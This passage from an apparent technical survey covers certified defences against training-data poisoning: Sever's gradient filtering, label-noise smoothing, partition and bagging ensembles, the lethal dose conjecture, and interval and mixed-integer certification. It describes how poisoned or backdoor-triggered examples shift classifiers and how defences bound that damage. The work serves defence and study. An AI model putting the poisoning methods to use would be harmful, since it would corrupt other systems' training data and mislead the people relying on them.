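Koh and colleagues doubted that better outlier detectors would solve the problem, because even a filter that perfectly recognised realistic examples would still let an attacker shift the statistics of some common distributions. They considered changing the loss instead. If training minimised the number of errors, an attacker who supplied a share ε of the training set could add at most ε/(1 − ε) to the training error, or about 3.1 percentage points for ε = 0.03. This bound does not hold for the hinge loss. However, minimising the number of errors is computationally hard in general.

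Robust statistics, the study of estimates that stay accurate when some of the data is bad, offered another approach. Its older methods work poorly in high dimensions. With Enron's 5,116 features, each with a standard deviation of 1, a distance filter needs a radius of about 72. If 3 per cent of the data is poison, all placed 72 units from the centre in the same direction, the average moves by 0.03 × 72, or about 2.2 standard deviations.

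Measuring the variance in that direction easily reveals the same poison, because the variance rises from 1 to about 150. To add no more than 1 to the variance, the poison must stay within about 5.8 units of the average, so it can move the average by only 0.17. In general, the shift is at most about √ε standard deviations, however many features there are. In 2016 two groups of computer scientists published the first efficient methods for estimating averages in high dimensions based on this kind of idea.

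Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2018), in *Sever*, applied it to the training of models. (Jacob Steinhardt, the lead author of the 2017 bound, was one of them.) Their algorithm, also called Sever, examines gradients, because poison can do harm only through its effect on the weights. It works as follows:

1. Train the model on all the data.
2. Calculate the gradient of each example's loss at the trained weights, and subtract the average gradient.
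3. Find the direction in which these gradients vary most.
4. Score each example by the square of its gradient's length in that direction.
5. Delete the examples with the highest scores, and start again with the rest.

In the KKT example above, ten false points at −10.5 produced θ = −0.05. At that θ, each false point has a gradient of 10.5 and each honest point has a gradient of −1, so their scores are about 109 and 1.1. Sever deletes the false points, and retraining gives θ = 1. The loss filter would have deleted honest points, because their loss is 1.05, compared with 0.475 for the false points. Deleting the points with the largest gradients would also work when there is only one feature. With thousands of features, honest gradients are also long, but they point in many different directions.

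### What Sever guarantees

The theorem covers a stronger attacker than the one in the 2017 game, one who can inspect the whole sample and replace any share ε of it, including by removing honest examples. It requires that, at every permitted θ, the honest gradients have variance at most σ² in every direction and an average within σ√ε of the true average gradient. With probability at least 0.9, Sever then returns weights at which the gradient of the true average loss is no larger than a constant times σ√ε, plus a small allowance for inexact training. If the loss is convex, the model's average loss is also close to the best achievable. The number of features does not appear in the error bound.

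This version of Sever deletes each example with a probability proportional to its score, and stops when the remaining variance is small. Diakonikolas and colleagues prove that it deletes, on average, at least as many poisoned examples as clean ones.

The result is weaker for hinge loss. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the extra loss is of the order of ε^¼, which is 0.32 for 1 per cent poison. The theorem also requires the number of examples to be of the order of the number of features divided by ε. For Enron at 1 per cent poison, that is about 500,000 emails, but the dataset has only 4,137. The theorem therefore gives a reason to expect the method to work, but no usable figure for this spam filter.

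The 2017 bound is a number for one dataset, filter and budget, which anyone can compare with the damage from an actual attack. Sever's guarantee applies to every dataset from a suitable distribution, with constants that nobody has to calculate. Unlike the oracle, Sever is a defence that a company could run. Its guarantee also extends to models whose loss is not convex, although there it ensures only that Sever finds a point where the loss is nearly flat. Like the 2017 bound, the guarantee does not let a company certify its own poisoned data, because it depends on the variance of the honest gradients, which the company cannot measure without knowing which examples are honest.

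### Sever on spam

Diakonikolas and colleagues tested a simpler version, which deletes a fixed share of the highest-scoring examples in each of a fixed number of rounds. They attacked it on Enron with the methods of Koh and colleagues, in 96 settings. With 1 per cent poison and two rounds of deletion, the worst error was 7.34 per cent. The other defences, which included filters based on distance, loss and gradient length, had worst errors between 13.43 and 20.48 per cent.

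With 3 per cent poison, Sever kept the error at or below 7 per cent in 42 of 48 attacks, and its worst error was 13.53 per cent. The higher errors in the other six attacks had the same cause. The poisoned model fitted some of the false emails so well that their loss and gradient were zero, so Sever gave them low scores. After Sever had deleted the rest of the poison and retrained, the model no longer fitted these emails and their scores rose, but Sever had already finished its two rounds of filtering. A third round reduced the error to 7.4 per cent or less in all six cases.

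These are good results, but the researchers added the third round after seeing which attacks had succeeded. They also used the true amount of poison, which a real defender would have to guess, to set the share of emails to delete. Koh and colleagues had designed the attacks for other filters. Diakonikolas and colleagues partly made up for this by choosing the attack settings that hurt Sever most. In a separate test on drug data, they adjusted their own attack to do as much damage to Sever as possible, and the error remained fairly small. But adjusting an existing attack's settings is a weaker test than designing a new attack, and Koh and colleagues suggested that attacking Sever would be useful future work.

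### Later doubts

An attack can exploit data that do not meet the theorem's conditions. Diakonikolas and colleagues acknowledge that real gradients often vary a lot in a few directions and little in the others. The limit σ² must then be high enough for the direction with the most variation, which leaves an attacker more room in every direction.

Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2026), in *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings*, argue that the assumptions behind Sever and similar defences usually fail when attackers try to avoid detection. They study models trained on sensor data to predict a number. An attacker who finds a flaw in one sensor can often take over many others of the same make with little extra effort, and so can add many poisoned data points that are each only slightly wrong. Their attacker does not know which defence is in use, yet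 they report that some defences did more harm than having none. They argue that Sever's theorem, which allows an error that grows with √ε and applies only below some limit on ε, may not cover real attacks, but they do not claim to have disproved it.

Researchers have also tested poisoning defences less severely than evasion defences. *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)* (2021) makes this point about adaptive attacks, which attackers design with the defence in mind. Unlike most filters, Sever has a proof behind it, but the evidence of how well it works in practice still comes mainly from its inventors' experiments.

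Yang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman (2022), in *Not All Poisons are Created Equal*, studied targeted attacks that alter training images slightly so that a neural network misclassifies one chosen image. When they trained networks from scratch on 500 altered images, only about 8 per cent of those images were responsible for the attack's success. The gradients of these images moved away from those of the rest of their class and from each other. The proposed defence deletes images whose gradients are isolated, whereas Sever looks for gradients that vary together in one direction. Sever's guarantee would give little protection against these attacks because, like the 2017 bound, it limits only the average loss, which one misclassified image hardly changes.

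## 2020 to 2023: voting over many models to certify single predictions

In *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing*, Rosenfeld, Winston and colleagues (2020) turned from the average loss to asking whether an attacker with a given budget could have changed a particular prediction. They had in mind decisions such as loans and parole, where a proof that a classifier judges most people correctly is of little use to an applicant it has turned down.

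The narrower question is also easier to answer. The 2017 bound needed clean data and a convex loss. A per-prediction certificate compares two runs of the same procedure, one on the defender's training set and one on a slightly different set, and doesn't use the correct label. If each training example can affect only a small part of the result, the comparison holds regardless of how training works, even for a neural network.

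### Noise in the training labels

Rosenfeld and colleagues adapted randomised smoothing, a defence against evasion. In its original form, the defender classifies many copies of an input, each with different random noise added, and takes the majority answer. A slightly altered input produces nearly the same collection of noisy copies, so the alteration can't overturn a clear majority.

Rosenfeld and colleagues put the noise in the training labels instead. In principle, the defender flips each label with probability q, trains a classifier on the result, classifies the input, and repeats this many times. Let p be the share of these classifiers that give the winning answer in a two-class problem. No attacker who changes r labels can overturn that answer if

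r ≤ log(1 / (4p(1 − p))) / (2(1 − 2q) log((1 − q)/q))

For a given p, a larger q raises the certificate, but the added noise also makes the classifiers worse, which brings p closer to a half.

With q = 0.3 and 99 per cent of the vote, the formula certifies four flipped labels. Certifying 100 would require that only about one classifier in 10³⁰ differ from the majority, which nobody can establish by training classifiers and counting votes. Rosenfeld and colleagues therefore calculated a limit on the vote. They fitted a linear classifier by least squares, with labels of 0 and 1, because its score for an input is a weighted sum of the training labels, with weights that depend only on the features. Random flips make the score a sum of independent random terms, and the Chernoff bound, a standard inequality, limits the chance that the sum falls on the wrong side of ½. The calculation needs no sampling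 and takes about as long as ordinary classification.

On Dogfish, Rosenfeld and colleagues could change an undefended network's prediction for more than 99 per cent of the test photographs by flipping at most 23 of the 1,800 training labels. Their own classifier labelled 81.3 per cent of the photographs correctly with predictions certified against 23 flips. On CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes, its certified accuracy was 50 per cent against 175 flips. The IMDB film reviews were again difficult, with accuracy of only about 79 per cent even without an attack.

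The certificate covers only attacks on labels. It also requires features that the attacker cannot influence, so Rosenfeld and colleagues took them from networks trained on other images, or learned them from the training images without using the labels.

### One example, one vote

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, gave a certificate against an attacker who adds and deletes whole examples. The defence works as follows:

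1. Choose a number of parts, k, and a hash function, a fixed rule that turns an example's content into a whole number. For images, Levine and Feizi added up the pixel values.
2. Divide each example's number by k and use the remainder to assign the example to a part.
3. Train one model on each part.
4. To classify an input, let all k models vote, and return the class with the most votes. If classes tie, return the one with the lowest class number.

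The hash must depend only on the example itself. If the defender assigned examples to parts in rotation, inserting one example at the start of the dataset would move every later example to a different part and could change every vote.

Training must also produce the same model every time it runs on the same part. Neural network training normally involves random choices and depends on the order of the data, so Levine and Feizi sorted the examples in each part and fixed the random seed.

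Suppose training sets T and U differ by ρ insertions and deletions. Each inserted or deleted example belongs to exactly one part, so at most ρ parts differ between T and U. The other parts are identical and produce the same models, which cast the same votes. Therefore, at most ρ votes can change.

A changed vote does the most harm if it goes from the winner to the runner-up, because the winner loses one vote and the runner-up gains one. The margin between them shrinks by 2. After ρ changes it is at least the original margin minus 2ρ, so the winner keeps its place as long as that figure is positive, or zero if the tie rule favours the winner. If class c wins with n_c votes, the certificate is

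ρ̄ = (n_c − the largest value of n_c′ + t_c′ among the other classes) ÷ 2, rounded down

Here n_c′ is the number of votes for a rival class c′, and t_c′ is 1 if the rival would win a tie and 0 if it would lose one.

Suppose that 100 models vote on an email, 73 for "spam" and 27 for "ham". An attacker who changes 23 votes can bring the result to 50–50. If ties go to "spam", the prediction stands and the certificate is 23. If ties go to "ham", those 23 changes flip the prediction, so the certificate is 22.

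An altered example counts as two changes, a deletion and an insertion, because the old and new versions may fall into different parts. A certificate of 23 therefore covers 11 altered emails. An attacker who knows the hash function can easily write examples that fall into chosen parts, but this does not help, because the certificate holds even if every false example spoils a different model. It applies in the same way to inputs that carry a backdoor trigger.

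### Certifying from data that may be poisoned

T and U are interchangeable in this proof, so the defender can start from either. Suppose a company's training set may contain up to 20 false examples, so that the clean version, which the company never sees, is at most 20 changes away. If the company trains the ensemble on the data it has and a prediction is certified against 20 or more changes, training on the clean data would have given the same prediction, which the 2017 bound did not guarantee.

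An attacker can make certificates smaller. Each change lowers the margin by at most 2 and so the certificate by at most 1. If the clean data would certify a prediction against 40 changes, its certificate is still at least 20 after an attacker makes 20 changes. A prediction that the clean data would certify against only 25 changes is also safe from those 20, but the company may see a certificate as low as 5 and be unable to tell that the prediction is safe.

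The company still has to estimate the attacker's budget some other way. It also doesn't learn whether the prediction is correct, because an ensemble that has learned a mistake from unpoisoned data can vote for that mistake by a wide margin.

### How much the votes certify

Researchers report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the ensemble classifies correctly and certifies at a given budget. Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation*, reran the partition method at a range of budgets. They used CIFAR-10, the full MNIST set (60,000 training images of all ten digits) and GTSRB (39,209 images of German traffic signs in 43 classes).

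| Dataset | Parts (k) | Accuracy without attack | Certified accuracy, by number of insertions and deletions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST | 1,200 | 95.8% | 94.1% at 50; 92.1% at 100; 86.5% at 200; 61.8% at 400 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 70.2% | 58.1% at 5; 46.4% at 10; 19.4% at 20 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 55.8% | 44.3% at 10; 34.0% at 20; 13.6% at 50 |
| GTSRB | 50 | 88.8% | 82.3% at 5; 74.2% at 10; 14.3% at 24 |

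An ordinary network trained on all the data correctly classifies more than 99 per cent of MNIST's digits and more than 90 per cent of CIFAR-10's photographs. Partitioning therefore lowers accuracy by a few percentage points on the digits and by 20 or more on the photographs, even without an attack.

The two CIFAR-10 rows show the trade-off in choosing k, the number of models. A certificate can't exceed k/2, so 50 models can't certify more than 25 changes. With 250 models the limit rises to 125, but each model trains on only about 200 photographs and, on average, classifies 35 per cent of the test photographs correctly. With 1,000 models, Levine and Feizi found that the ensemble's accuracy fell to 44.5 per cent, so it could no longer certify half of the test set against even one change.

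Splitting the training set works far better on digits. Levine and Feizi also split MNIST into 3,000 parts of about 20 images. The average model was wrong half the time, but the vote was right on 93.4 per cent of the test digits and certified half of all test digits against 509 changes to the training set. The models made different mistakes, so the wrong votes were spread over nine classes and the correct class usually still had the most votes.

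### When only the labels are suspect

If the attacker can change labels but not images, every model can safely learn from all the images, and only the labels need to be divided among them. Levine and Feizi's second method first learned features from all the images, without their labels, then trained each model on those features using the labels from only one part of the training set. One flipped label still changes at most one vote, but the models are much more accurate.

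On CIFAR-10 with 1,000 parts, accuracy without attack rose from 44.5 to 89.0 per cent. The ensemble certified half of the test photographs against 392 flipped labels, compared with the 175 that Rosenfeld and colleagues had reached.

For the 1s and 7s of MNIST, Levine and Feizi went further and gave each model a single label. They first sorted the 13,007 training images into two clusters without using any labels, then treated each labelled image as one vote on which cluster contained the 1s. This method classified 95.5 per cent of the test digits correctly and certified each of those predictions against 5,952 flipped labels, or 45.8 per cent of the training set. Because the clusters had already separated the digits, the labels added little beyond identifying which cluster was which, and an attacker would have had to flip nearly half the labels to change the result. The certificate depends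 on trusting the images, however, because an attacker who could add images could alter the clusters.

### Random samples instead of fixed parts

Jia, Cao and Gong (2020), in *Intrinsic Certified Robustness of Bagging against Data Poisoning Attacks*, obtained certificates from bagging, a much older statistical method for making predictions more stable. The defender draws many random samples of s examples from the training set, with replacement, and trains a model on each. A few poisoned examples appear in only a small share of the samples.

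If an attacker alters r of the N training examples, and each model trains on s examples drawn at random with replacement, the share of samples that contain at least one altered example is 1 − (1 − r/N)ˢ. In the worst case, every model trained on those samples switches its vote from the winning class to the runner-up, so the prediction is safe if the winner leads by more than twice that share. With 100 altered digits in a training set of 60,000, and samples of 100 digits each, about 15.4 per cent of the samples are affected, and the winner needs a lead of about 31 percentage points.

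Jia and colleagues proved that this certificate is the best possible without assumptions about how the individual models learn. Using 1,000 models, each trained on a sample of 100 digits, they certified 91.1 per cent of MNIST's test digits against 100 changes of any kind to the training set.

The formula uses the vote shares over models trained on every possible sample, which are too many to train. Jia and colleagues instead estimated the shares from 1,000 models and allowed for enough sampling error that, with 99.9 per cent confidence, all the certificates for the 10,000 test digits are correct. With this allowance, even a unanimous vote counts as a share of only about 98.2 per cent. Wang and colleagues argue that this approach has a practical problem for an online service, because the chance of at least one wrong certificate grows as new inputs arrive. Partition certificates avoid this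 problem because they are exact.

Wang and colleagues also report that partitioning certifies more than methods based on random samples. On CIFAR-10, it certified over 46 per cent of the test photographs against 10 changes, while the other methods stayed below 40 per cent. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the threat models differ somewhat. Jia and colleagues, who use bagging, count an altered example as one change, while Levine and Feizi, who use partitioning, count it as two. Against an attacker who alters 100 MNIST digits, bagging therefore certifies 91.1 per cent of the test digits and partitioning 86.5 per cent, its figure for 200 changes. Against an attacker who only adds 100 digits, partitioning certifies 92.1 per cent, about level with bagging. The networks and sample sizes also differed, so neither comparison settles which method is better.

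Differential privacy could already provide certificates before either method appeared. It adds noise during training so that no single person's data can noticeably affect the model, which also limits what a poisoner can do. In tests by Jia and colleagues on the 1s and 7s, a method of this type certified none of the test digits against 50 changes, while bagging certified 96.95 per cent of them.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2020), in *A Framework of Randomized Selection Based Certified Defenses Against Data Poisoning Attacks*, extended the argument to other ways of drawing random samples. They also considered a defender who knows that certain examples are clean. The defender can give those examples to every model and draw only the others at random, which makes each model stronger without giving the attacker more influence.

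### Overlapping parts and run-offs

The partition certificate pessimistically assumes that every model the attacker reaches had been voting for the winner. Wang and colleagues' Finite Aggregation instead counts how many of those models had been. With k = 50 and an overlap of d = 32, the defender hashes the data into 1,600 small parts and trains 1,600 models, each on 32 of the parts. Each model still trains on about a fiftieth of the data, and each example still reaches a fiftieth of the models, which is now 32 models instead of one.

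For each small part, the defender checks how the 32 models that use it currently vote. A model that already votes for the runner-up can't reduce the winner's lead any further. In the 73–27 example with k = 100, a changed example normally reduces the winner's 46-point lead by 2 percentage points. If every group of models that shares a part also split 73 to 27, the reduction would be 1 + 0.73 − 0.27 = 1.46 points, and the certificate would rise from 23 to 31. Real groups vary, and the defender has to assume that the attacker picks the groups with the most votes for the winner, so 31 is the most that this method could give here.

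The measured gains were smaller. Certified accuracy rose by at most 3.05 percentage points on MNIST, 3.87 on CIFAR-10 and 4.77 on GTSRB, and accuracy without an attack hardly changed. These gains require 32 times as many models, so at the speed of Levine and Feizi's runs, training the CIFAR-10 ensemble on one graphics processor would take about 40 hours instead of 75 minutes.

*Run-Off Election* (2023) adds a second vote, in which the models choose between the top two classes from the first. This requires no extra models or further training, because each neural network already scores every class.

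Suppose that 100 models classify a photograph, with 40 votes for "cat", 35 for "dog" and 25 spread over eight other classes, none of which gets more than 5. The margin of 5 gives a certificate of only 2. If 20 of those 25 models prefer "cat" to "dog", "cat" wins the run-off 60 to 40, and an attacker has to change about 10 votes to reverse it. The certificate must also cover attacks that change which two classes reach the run-off. Such an attack would take at least 15 changes here, because a class with 5 votes has to catch up with one that has 35.

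The second round helps most when the votes are scattered, which happens when there are many classes and the models are weak. In a two-class problem such as spam filtering, it adds nothing because the first round already chose between the same two classes.

### Certificates added up

Certified accuracy is calculated as if the attacker could use the full budget separately against each test input. A real attacker has to choose one set of false examples for all of them, and a set that changes one prediction may not change another. Wang and colleagues give an example with two test inputs, where the budget is enough to change either prediction but not both. The certified accuracy is then 0 per cent, although no single attack within the budget can reduce the real accuracy below 50 per cent.

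Chen, Li and colleagues (2022), in *On Collective Robustness of Bagging Against Data Poisoning*, computed the largest number of predictions that one attack can change at once. This is an integer optimisation problem in which the attacker chooses which examples to poison. When Wang and colleagues made a similar calculation for a single change on CIFAR-10 with 50 parts, the guaranteed accuracy rose from 67.85 to 68.79 per cent. The gain is small, but an attacker limited to a single change has little to spread around.

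Certificates for single predictions also guarantee a minimum overall accuracy. If an ensemble certifies 61.8 per cent of the test digits against 400 changes, no attack of that size can push its accuracy on the test set below 61.8 per cent. A guarantee about overall accuracy doesn't certify single predictions, because a proof that at most 7 per cent of predictions are wrong doesn't identify which ones.

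| | Loss bound of 2017 | Partition certificate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What it limits | Average loss on new inputs | Any change in the prediction on one input |
| Attacker | Adds examples | Adds and deletes examples |
| Model | One with a convex loss, such as an SVM | Any whose training is repeatable |
| Data needed to compute it | Clean data | The training set as it is |
| Approximations | Two, plus a third if the filter learns from the data | None |
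| Budgets with useful results | Up to 30 per cent, if the defender knows the true class centres | Usually under 1 per cent |

The last row is the main argument for the older approach, though the 30 per cent figure depends on an oracle defence.

### The lethal dose

Finite Aggregation improved the certificates by only a few points. In *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022) proposed a limit on how much poisoning any defence can withstand. Suppose that even the best learning method needs n clean examples to predict a given input reliably. They conjecture that no defence trained on N examples can then withstand more than N/n changes, up to a constant factor. With more changes than that, an attacker who knows the distribution of the clean data could reduce any learner to guessing on that input.

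The reasoning starts by supposing that the data could come from either of two sources, and that the right prediction for the input depends on which. Let δ be the total variation distance between the sources, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one event. A learner needs at least about 1/δ examples to tell the sources apart with confidence. An attacker can make data from one source look exactly like data from the other by changing, on average, a share δ of it. With δ = 0.01, the learner needs at least about 100 examples, and the attacker has to change about 1 per cent of the training set, or 600 examples out of 60,000.

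Wang and colleagues proved the conjecture in three artificial settings, and in each the dose was inversely proportional to n. In the easiest setting, the inputs fall into perfectly separate groups, one per class, and the learner only has to learn which label belongs to which group. With k classes, this takes on the order of k examples. Each group makes up 1/k of the data, so an attacker who swaps the labels of two groups changes a share of about 2/k, and nothing in the data reveals the swap. In the hardest setting, the inputs have nothing in common and the learner can only memorise them. In the third, each class follows a bell curve in many dimensions.

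The statement is still a conjecture for general tasks. It also leaves a constant unspecified, and a defender needs to know whether the limit is 50 changes or 500. Suya and colleagues add that the statement may overestimate how effective availability attacks are, because it treats each test input separately, and an attacker may be unable to poison many inputs at once with the same examples.

Splitting N training examples into parts of n gives N/n models, and a vote of 73% to 27% certifies a prediction against about 0.23 × N/n changes. If the conjecture is true, no defence can beat this by more than a constant factor, so better ways of counting votes can improve only that constant. To do substantially better, a defender would need models that learn from fewer examples, so that the same data could be split into more parts.

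Wang and colleagues tested this with data augmentation, which creates extra training images by distorting existing ones. With stronger augmentation, models reached the same accuracy with half the data on CIFAR-10 and a quarter to a third of the data on GTSRB. The budget that the ensemble could certify at a similar accuracy roughly doubled on CIFAR-10 and more than tripled on GTSRB. These gains are much larger than those of Finite Aggregation, as the conjecture predicts.

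The conjecture may also explain why some defences seem to beat partitioning. Nearest-neighbour classifiers, which label an input by the training examples closest to it, had certified much larger budgets on CIFAR-10 when low accuracy was acceptable. Their advantage came from their image features, which let a model learn something from very few examples. When Wang and colleagues built the partition ensemble from models that used the same features, it did about as well.

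### The price of voting

A certificate can cover at most half the models. Splitting N training examples into parts of n gives N/n models, so a vote can certify a prediction against poisoning of at most 1/(2n) of the training set. This limit is 1 per cent for parts of 50 examples and 0.05 per cent for parts of 1,000. To match the 3 per cent budget that Koh and colleagues used against the outlier filters, a defender would need parts of at most 16 examples and a unanimous vote. Collecting more data doesn't change the limit if the parts stay the same size.

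Levine and Feizi's typical results are well below these ceilings. They certified half of the test images against 509 changes on MNIST (0.85 per cent of the training set) and 9 on CIFAR-10 (0.018 per cent). Anyone who can upload images to a website could easily add nine false photographs. The certificates suit settings where each false example is expensive or risky for the attacker, or where the defender has other evidence that there can be only a few.

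Dividing the data reduces accuracy most on rare cases. Suppose that only 30 of a mail service's 60,000 training emails are hospital appointment letters. With 1,200 parts, at most 30 models are trained on any of these letters, and the other 1,170 can classify them only by their resemblance to other mail. The GTSRB results show how quickly accuracy can fall when there are many classes. Going from 50 parts to 100 cut each model's training data from about 18 images per type of sign to about 9, and the ensemble's accuracy on the test signs fell from 88.8 to 55.6 per cent.

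Training is less of a burden than the number of models suggests, at least for plain partitioning, because each example goes to only one model. Levine and Feizi's figures imply that training the 1,200 MNIST models takes about six and a half hours on one graphics processor, and the defender can train them in parallel. But the defender must store every model and run all of them on each input. Voting also requires a fixed list of possible answers, which a model that writes free text does not have.

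A pretrained network can make the models much stronger, since each then has less to learn from its own part of the training data. Jia and colleagues considerably raised their certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 by using features from a network trained on ImageNet, a large public collection of photographs. The certificate then holds only if nobody has poisoned ImageNet.

Rose, Lycklama and colleagues (2024) noted in *UTrace* that most certified defences still worked by training a large ensemble. A few instead derived their certificates by analysing how one particular algorithm learns, which requires only a single model.

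## 2024 to 2026: certificates for the training process itself

A vote-based certificate requires the defender to train many models, each on a small share of the data, so it cannot certify a single network trained on all the data. Sosnin, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training*, introduced a method for this case called Abstract Gradient Training. It follows the network's training step by step and calculates an interval for each parameter. The parameter must stay within that interval under any attack within the budget. Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues (2025), in *Abstract Gradient Training*, extended the method to attackers who delete examples, and compared the fast calculation with slower ones that give tighter bounds.

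### Enclosing every parameter

Neural networks usually learn by stochastic gradient descent. The software takes a batch of b training examples, calculates the gradient of the loss for each, and moves the parameters a small step against the average:

θ ← θ − η × (average gradient)

Here η is the step size. The software then repeats the update with the next batch. A false example changes θ directly when its batch comes up. It also affects every later step, because the gradients of the honest examples depend on θ.

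Abstract Gradient Training keeps a lower and an upper end for each parameter:

1. Set both ends to the parameter's starting value, which the attacker cannot change.
2. For each example in the batch, find the lowest and highest gradient it could have when every parameter may lie anywhere in its interval.
3. Find the lowest and highest average gradient that the batch could have after the attacker has tampered with up to r of its examples.
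4. Move the lower end of each interval using the highest average gradient, and the upper end using the lowest.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for every batch.
6. To certify a prediction, run the input through the network with the final intervals in place of the parameters. The prediction is safe if the lowest possible score of the predicted class is above the highest possible score of every other class.

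Steps 2 and 6 use interval arithmetic. If a weight lies between 0.9 and 1.1 and its input is 2, the product lies between 1.8 and 2.2. If the next weight lies between −0.1 and 0.3, the next product lies between −0.22 and 0.66. Computing a network's output or its gradients takes a long chain of such operations.

Step 3 depends on the threat model. An attacker who can alter examples only slightly can change their gradients only by a limited amount, which interval arithmetic can bound. An attacker who can replace an example with anything could produce a gradient of any size. The defender therefore has to clip gradients, cutting off every component above κ or below −κ. The highest average gradient for one parameter is then

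(1/b) × (the sum of the b − r largest upper bounds + rκ)

The average gradient is highest when the attacker removes the r examples with the smallest gradients and adds r examples with the largest gradient allowed. It is lowest when the attacker removes the r examples with the largest gradients and adds r examples with the smallest gradient allowed. If the attacker can only delete examples, no new gradients enter the average, so clipping is unnecessary. This threat model gave the narrowest intervals in the 2025 tests.

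According to the 2024 abstract, the guarantees require no change to the learning algorithm. This is true for small alterations, but the guarantees against arbitrary replacements require clipping, which is a common change to the algorithm. The certificate also applies only to a single training run with fixed starting values, batch order and settings.

### How the intervals widen

Suppose that κ = 1, the batch size is 100, the attacker replaces two examples in each batch, and η = 0.1. In the worst case, the attacker replaces two clean examples with gradient −1 with two poisoned ones with gradient +1. This changes the sum of the gradients by 4, the average by 0.04 and the parameter by 0.004. Over 500 steps, the parameter could shift by up to 2.0 in either direction. A weight that would have been 0.5 could then be anywhere from −1.5 to 2.5, so the defender can't be sure of its sign.

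That calculation ignores the gradients of the honest examples, which make things worse. For the hundred points on a line from the earlier sections, with the squared loss ½(1 − yθx)² and all 100 points in one batch, every honest point has the gradient θ − 1. If an attack pushes θ from 1 to 1.01, the honest points pull it about a tenth of the way back at the next step, so the disturbance fades in actual training.

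Interval arithmetic misses this. It combines the highest θ with the lowest gradient, although the lowest gradient occurs only when θ itself is lowest. An interval that should shrink by about 10 per cent per step therefore grows by about 10 per cent. With two replaced points per step, its width follows

new width = 1.098 × old width + 0.004

Starting from θ = 1, the lower bound on θ falls below zero after 42 steps, and the method can no longer rule out a reversed classifier. But a real attacker who replaced two points at every step could never move θ more than about 0.02 from 1.

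The way the method counts the attacker's budget also makes the bounds looser. It lets the attacker tamper with r examples in every batch, because tracking which batches the attacker has already used would be much harder. With 10,000 training examples, 500 steps of 100 examples make five passes through the data. Over those passes, two false examples in the whole dataset can directly move a parameter by at most 0.02, a hundredth of the 2.0 that the intervals allow for. If the poison is spread evenly over the batches, the same certificate covers 200 false examples instead of two, but Sosnin and colleagues can give only a probability that the poison is spread this way.

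The method also chooses the worst r examples separately for each parameter, although a real attacker must choose the same examples for all parameters. Deep networks and tasks with many classes loosen the bounds further. To get useful guarantees, Sosnin and colleagues often had to train with larger batches or for fewer passes than usual.

### What the intervals certified

The 2024 experiments follow that procedure. For each of the last two rows of the table, the researchers first trained the whole network on trusted data, then trained only its final layers on the suspect data.

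| Task | Part trained on suspect data | Batch size | Tampering considered, per batch | Seconds per step (ordinary training) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Household power use | One hidden layer of 50 units | 10,000 | Up to all 10,000 readings, altered slightly | 0.25 (0.12) |
| MNIST digits | Classifier on 32 features | 60,000 | Flipped labels | 1.6 (1.1) |
| Retinal scans, normal or abnormal | Dense layer of 100 units | 6,000 | Up to 600 scans, by label, content or both | 0.96 (0.10) |
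| Steering angle from a car's camera | Dense layers of 100, 50 and 10 units | 10,000 | 300 angles, each changed by up to 0.01 | 53 (42) |

The MNIST row covers three training steps, because each batch contained the whole training set. Sosnin and colleagues say the method usually takes less than twice as long as ordinary training, though it took almost ten times as long on the retinal scans.

The clearest practical result comes from the scans. The first round of training left out the rarest disease, and the second added it from a source that might contain wrong labels. As long as fewer than about 600 of the 3,000 new scans in a batch had wrong labels, the certified accuracy stayed above that of the model before the second round, so the hospital could be sure the new data had done more good than harm. The guarantee was weaker when the attacker could alter the scans as well as the labels.

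The researchers compared their method with two older ones on MNIST, using flipped labels only. It certified more than the randomised smoothing of Rosenfeld and colleagues when there were few flips, but it never beat the partition method of Levine and Feizi. However, the partition ensemble contained 3,000 models and took about 20 hours to train, while the interval method took a few seconds.

A partition certificate covers a test input that carries a trigger, but it doesn't guarantee that the label is the same as without the trigger, because even a clean model may misclassify an altered image. The claim by Sosnin and colleagues that partition methods cannot deal with backdoors therefore needs some qualification. Interval bounds can cover changes to both the training data and the test input, by letting the test input vary within an interval too.

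On the retinal scans, certified accuracy under this stronger guarantee fell below 50 per cent when each pixel of the test image could change by only 0.009, even with no poisoned training data.

### Exact answers for small models

To avoid the slack, a defender can write the whole problem as a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. One such variable per training example indicates whether the attacker has tampered with it. Others indicate whether each unit of the network is switched on and whether each hinge loss is positive. Equations link the parameters before and after every training step. A solver then searches for the training set that pushes a parameter, or the final error, as far as possible.

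In 2025 Sosnin and colleagues compared the two approaches on 128 points arranged in two half-moons. The model was an SVM with ten parameters, trained on 14 batches, and the attacker could flip one label.

| Method | Total width of the ten intervals | Time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Interval arithmetic | 339.7 | 2.2 seconds |
| Linear approximation of the whole run | 207.7 | 157 seconds |
| Exact program for the whole run | 15.3 | 54 minutes |

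For a budget of one flip, the researchers could check the exact answer by retraining the model once for each possible flip. Both ends of every exact interval were reachable. The solver is still far from practical use, since 128 quick training runs give the same answer for this budget. The figure from the interval method is more than 20 times too wide, although a dataset this small is the worst case for that method.

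Even exact intervals give loose bounds, because a box around the reachable parameters also contains combinations that no attack produces. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues, 2026) removes this remaining looseness by including the test inputs in the same program. The solver tracks the damage done by the best attack found so far and a limit that no attack can exceed. When the two are equal, their shared value is the exact worst case. If time runs out first, the limit is still a valid certificate. Unlike the 2017 bound, the limit applies to errors on a given test set.

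The method is limited to small problems. All the experiments used a single linear layer and at most 320 training examples, with an hour of computing time for each problem. On 100 half-moon points, the solver proved the optimum for up to five flipped labels, without simply trying all of the roughly 75 million ways to choose five labels out of 100. From six flips onwards, it ran out of time and returned only a bound. On a diabetes dataset with 320 patients, the attacker could change 50 of the recorded outcomes and aimed to stop training from converging. The best attack made the training loss oscillate.

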